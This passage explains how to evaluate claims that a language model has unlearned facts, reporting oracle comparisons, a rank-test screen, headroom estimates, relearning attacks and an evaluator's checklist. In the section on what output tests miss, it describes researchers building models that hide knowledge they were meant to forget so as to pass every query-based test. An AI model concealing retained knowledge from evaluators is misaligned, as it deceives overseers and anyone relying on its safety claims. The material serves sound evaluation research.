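Before unlearning, some versions of the two smaller Llama models gave nearly identical predictions on both the material to be forgotten and the material to be retained, but they diverged once unlearning began. Matching outputs are therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to unlearning, as well as to how fast it will relearn.

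Training order also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer suppressed another. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two differently worded unsafe answers and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in six orders. They then unlearned only one of the unsafe wordings. The other wording survived in four of the orders. In the remaining two, both wordings became less likely than the refusal.

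These results are a good reason to test the specific model that will be released, because a method that worked on one model may leave more behind in another with a different training history. The experiments did not include an oracle, so they do not show how far any of the models ended up from one. The theorem also does not establish what methods that use retained data can achieve, which include most of the methods developers would seriously consider.

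### Invented facts with a matched oracle

Random variation between training runs is another reason the oracle is not a single model. Yang and Yeung measured this variation, then used models with known contents to find out which tests work without an oracle.

They invented facts about things that do not exist, so a model could not learn these facts from any other text. To produce the reference model, they continued pretraining a base model on four facts to forget and four to retain, mixed with Wikipedia text. For the oracle, they repeated the same training without the four facts to forget. The retained facts prevent an unlearning method from succeeding by simply restoring the base model, which has a loss of 6.6 nats on those facts, compared with 2.4 for the oracle.

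They did this for nine models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion weights, using five random seeds for each model. This gave 45 cells, each with its own reference model and oracle. In each cell, they ran several unlearning methods at several settings, producing 820 unlearned candidates in total.

To measure the noise in retraining, they rebuilt the oracle in three independent runs for one model per family and compared the runs fact by fact. For the median family, nine facts in ten moved by less than about 0.93 nats between runs, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. This figure ranged from 0.82 nats in the least noisy family to 2.92 in the noisiest, Qwen. An unlearned model shouldn't be expected to match an oracle more closely than one oracle matches another.

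The usual comparison measures the KL divergence from the oracle on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung took the candidates that looked adequate by this measure and tested them on the forgotten facts in new phrasings. The loss averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts the model had never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), so the candidates gave the right answers roughly 17 times the probability expected without any knowledge of the facts. Retraining noise cannot explain this gap, because noise on single facts should largely cancel over the 948 measurements in the average.

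One of the methods, KL reversion, resembles oracle matching. It trains the reference model to reproduce the base model's outputs on the forget facts, which the base model never learned. But it trains on only a few phrasings, and the facts remained recoverable through others. Lee and colleagues trained their student models to copy an oracle on about a billion tokens of Korean, so their match is probably much broader. An evaluator told that a model "matches the retrained model" should ask how much text, and what kinds, the comparison covered.

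### A screen that needs no oracle

Yang and Yeung propose a test that requires only the candidate, the base model and some additional invented facts that no model ever saw. For each forget fact, it records how much the candidate's loss differs from the base model's:

Δ = loss(candidate) − loss(base model).

The test subtracts the base model's loss from the candidate's loss on each forget fact and each never-learned fact, using held-out phrasings throughout. If unlearning worked, the two groups of differences should look alike, with any general damage affecting both. If the differences are consistently lower for the forget facts, the candidate retains some information about them. Suppose the base model has a loss of 9 nats on both kinds of fact, and the candidate has a loss of 6 on the forget facts and 8.8 on the never-learned facts. The differences are −3 and −0.2, and the gap between them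 indicates that some of the information remains.

A rank test checks whether the gap is too consistent to be chance, with a correction for testing many candidates at once. With m forget facts and n never-learned ones, the smallest p-value the test can give is one divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. For four of each, that is 1/70, or about 0.014. Rejecting even one of 20 candidates after the correction requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so a test with four of each can't reject any, however much the model retains. Adding twelve more never-learned facts lowers the smallest p-value to 1/4,845, or about 0.0002. In the experiment, this raised the number of rejected candidates from 0 to 498 out of 820. The additional facts require no training, only a few more queries.

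Yang and Yeung tested the screen on models with known contents, using phrasings they had held back until then. It rejected the reference model, which had learned the facts normally, in all 45 cells, and accepted the oracle, which had not learned them, in 44.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Among the 322 candidates that passed, the forget facts still differed from the never-learned ones by a median of 1.93 nats, about twice the typical retraining noise. Only 28 per cent of them were equivalent, within 0.93 nats, to a model that had never learned the facts. With only four forget facts per cell, the test can easily miss a moderate amount of remaining knowledge.

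Their attempt at a stricter certificate shows that fixed thresholds can reject even the oracle. A candidate had to pass the screen, have a loss of no more than 0.5 nats on the retained facts, and return to within 0.5 nats of the reference model after relearning the forget facts. Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed, but the thresholds were at fault, since the oracle passed in only 1 of the 45 cells. The reference model itself exceeded the limit on retained facts in 41 cells, because models this small do not learn the facts that well.

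Yang and Yeung then set limits relative to the oracle's own scores, with allowances for retraining noise, so an evaluator without an oracle could not apply them. In 15 of the cells, 38 candidates passed, and 29 of these came from the noisy Qwen family, where the allowance was largest. In those 15 cells, the chosen candidates were on average 0.80 nats from the oracle on new phrasings, while the candidates that best matched the oracle on the trained phrasings were 5.17 nats away. The second figure is more informative than the first, because the rules favour candidates with small distances of this kind.

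Even the screen needs a base model from before the unwanted material entered training. A company that finetuned a model on customer records will have one, but a company that wants to remove hazardous biology learned throughout pretraining won't, because no earlier version of the model has the same abilities without the biology. The facts in these experiments also came from the last few hundred training steps, and Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added so briefly is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

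### Facts that follow from the retained data

The screen relies on invented facts that nobody could work out, but real facts can often be worked out from other data. Suppose a forget set states that a fictional town is in Chile. If the retained data mention that the town's shops take Chilean pesos, the oracle will get the country right without having seen the statement. Without such a clue, it will have to guess, so the correct score after unlearning will be quite different.

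Yang and Yeung formalize this as a theorem. Let τ* be the oracle's loss on the forgotten facts, the level a good candidate should reach. Under assumptions about how candidates are ranked and separated, an evaluator without an oracle can always choose an adequate candidate if and only if τ* is computable from what the evaluator observes. The "only if" part holds because the evaluator must make the same choice in any two situations that look identical to it. If those situations have different values of τ*, then under the assumptions no candidate is adequate in both.

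This test does not work on TOFU. Its invented authors have biographies in a common style, and the oracle's loss on the forgotten ones is only about 0.5 to 2 nats, while comparable new questions give about 8. No reasonable unlearning could reach 8, so the screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. An evaluator should report this result as inconclusive.

An evaluator can check for this problem beforehand. The relevant quantity is the headroom, the oracle's loss on the forget facts minus the reference model's. Yang and Yeung estimate the oracle's loss by giving the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt:

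estimated headroom = loss(base model, given the evidence) − loss(reference model).

If the evidence brings the base model's loss down to 1.0 and the reference model's loss is 0.5, the headroom is only 0.5 and there is almost nothing to test. If the evidence does not help and the loss stays at 9.0, the headroom is 8.5 and the screen can work. Across 25 trials that varied how easily the facts followed from retained data, the rank correlation between estimated and true headroom was 0.97, with an average error of 1.7 nats, which is accurate enough to separate the extremes. The evaluator has to know which retained texts support which facts, and this may be the hardest part for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

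The headroom for hazardous knowledge probably ranges from very little, for a step that any competent chemist would infer from textbooks, to plenty, for a particular laboratory's unpublished measurement.

### What tests of outputs can miss

To see whether the tests could be fooled, Yang and Yeung built models that kept all the knowledge they were supposed to forget but concealed it in their outputs. In 12 of the 45 cells, one such model passed every test that relies on querying the model. Any evaluation based on queries has this weakness, because an evaluator can ask only a finite number of questions, and two models can agree on all of them while one still has the knowledge in its weights. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their claims to candidates whose makers were not trying to defeat the tests. They expect that a relearning attack or direct access to the weights would expose the concealed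 knowledge.

Ordinary unlearning can produce a similar gap with no intent to deceive. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested three methods with forget-quality scores between 0.92 and 0.999 on TOFU. Varied adversarial questions still drew out supposedly forgotten answers 73 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for the model before unlearning. These rates probably overstate what the models remember, because the study had no oracle for comparison and some answers are easy to guess, such as the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti. An AI judge scored the answers, and a human checker agreed with it in only seven of ten cases.

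Tests can also miss deletions that did happen. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models to study deletions they knew were real because retraining had left the example out. Standard tests on the models' predictions missed many of them. For 7.8 per cent of the examples in one comparison, the test detected the deletion only when it used more of the network's internal activations.

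A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Luo and colleagues trained models on every combination of 16 colours and 16 shapes except one, then sampled their outputs. A test that counted colours and shapes separately could not reliably identify any of the 256 possible deletions, because it ignored which colours appeared with which shapes. A test that counted the combinations identified all of them from the same samples.

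They also prove a lower limit on how much a test must measure. Suppose a linear test has to recognise each of n single deletions, and may respond to any other deletion at most ρ times as strongly. It then needs at least

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

independent features. For 1,000 possible deletions and ρ = 0.1, that is about 91. Sets of records are harder still, since a score that responds to the removal of one record can make a partial deletion look complete. A company that deletes a customer's photograph but not the address might pass such a test.

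When the evaluator has the model's weights, it makes sense to inspect its internals too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons in public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such findings can show an evaluator where to attack.

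### A checklist for an evaluator

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work. A clear failure at step 1 is enough to reject a claim of removal, whatever the later steps show.

1. Ask in words the developer has not used. Set aside phrasings, question formats and languages before unlearning begins, and keep some of them sealed until the final test. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends choosing the routes to test according to the claim, and these may include images, adversarial prompts and attempts to extract training text. Where a suitable base model exists, include plenty of similar facts that the model never learned. For facts that the retained data might reveal, estimate the headroom first.

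2. Measure the retained abilities. Report them for the original model, for the unlearned model and throughout any finetuning. Otherwise a broken model can pass for one that has forgotten.

3. Run a relearning attack against a baseline that never had the knowledge. For separate facts, Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts has chance as its baseline. Another option is to teach the unlearned model new facts of the same kind and difficulty, and compare how fast it learns those with how fast it relearns the forgotten ones. A broad skill such as a language is harder, because no matching skill may exist. The best substitute is a smaller model of the same design, for which the developer can afford to train an oracle and repeat the whole unlearning procedure. That tests the method at a smaller scale, and the result may not carry over to the larger model.

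4. Vary the attack. Try several learning rates, optimisers, lengths of training and mixtures of forgotten and harmless text, and report the strongest recovery. Run the same attacks on a model that has only suppressed the knowledge, to check that they work.

5. Write down what the tests did not cover. List the largest amount of finetuning, the kinds of data and the languages that the evaluator tried, and say whether anyone inspected the weights and whether the developer knew the questions in advance. "We recovered none of 200 held-out facts after finetuning on 10 million tokens at six learning rates" is a claim that a reader can weigh and another team can try to break. "The model has forgotten" is not, and no combination of these tests would justify it.
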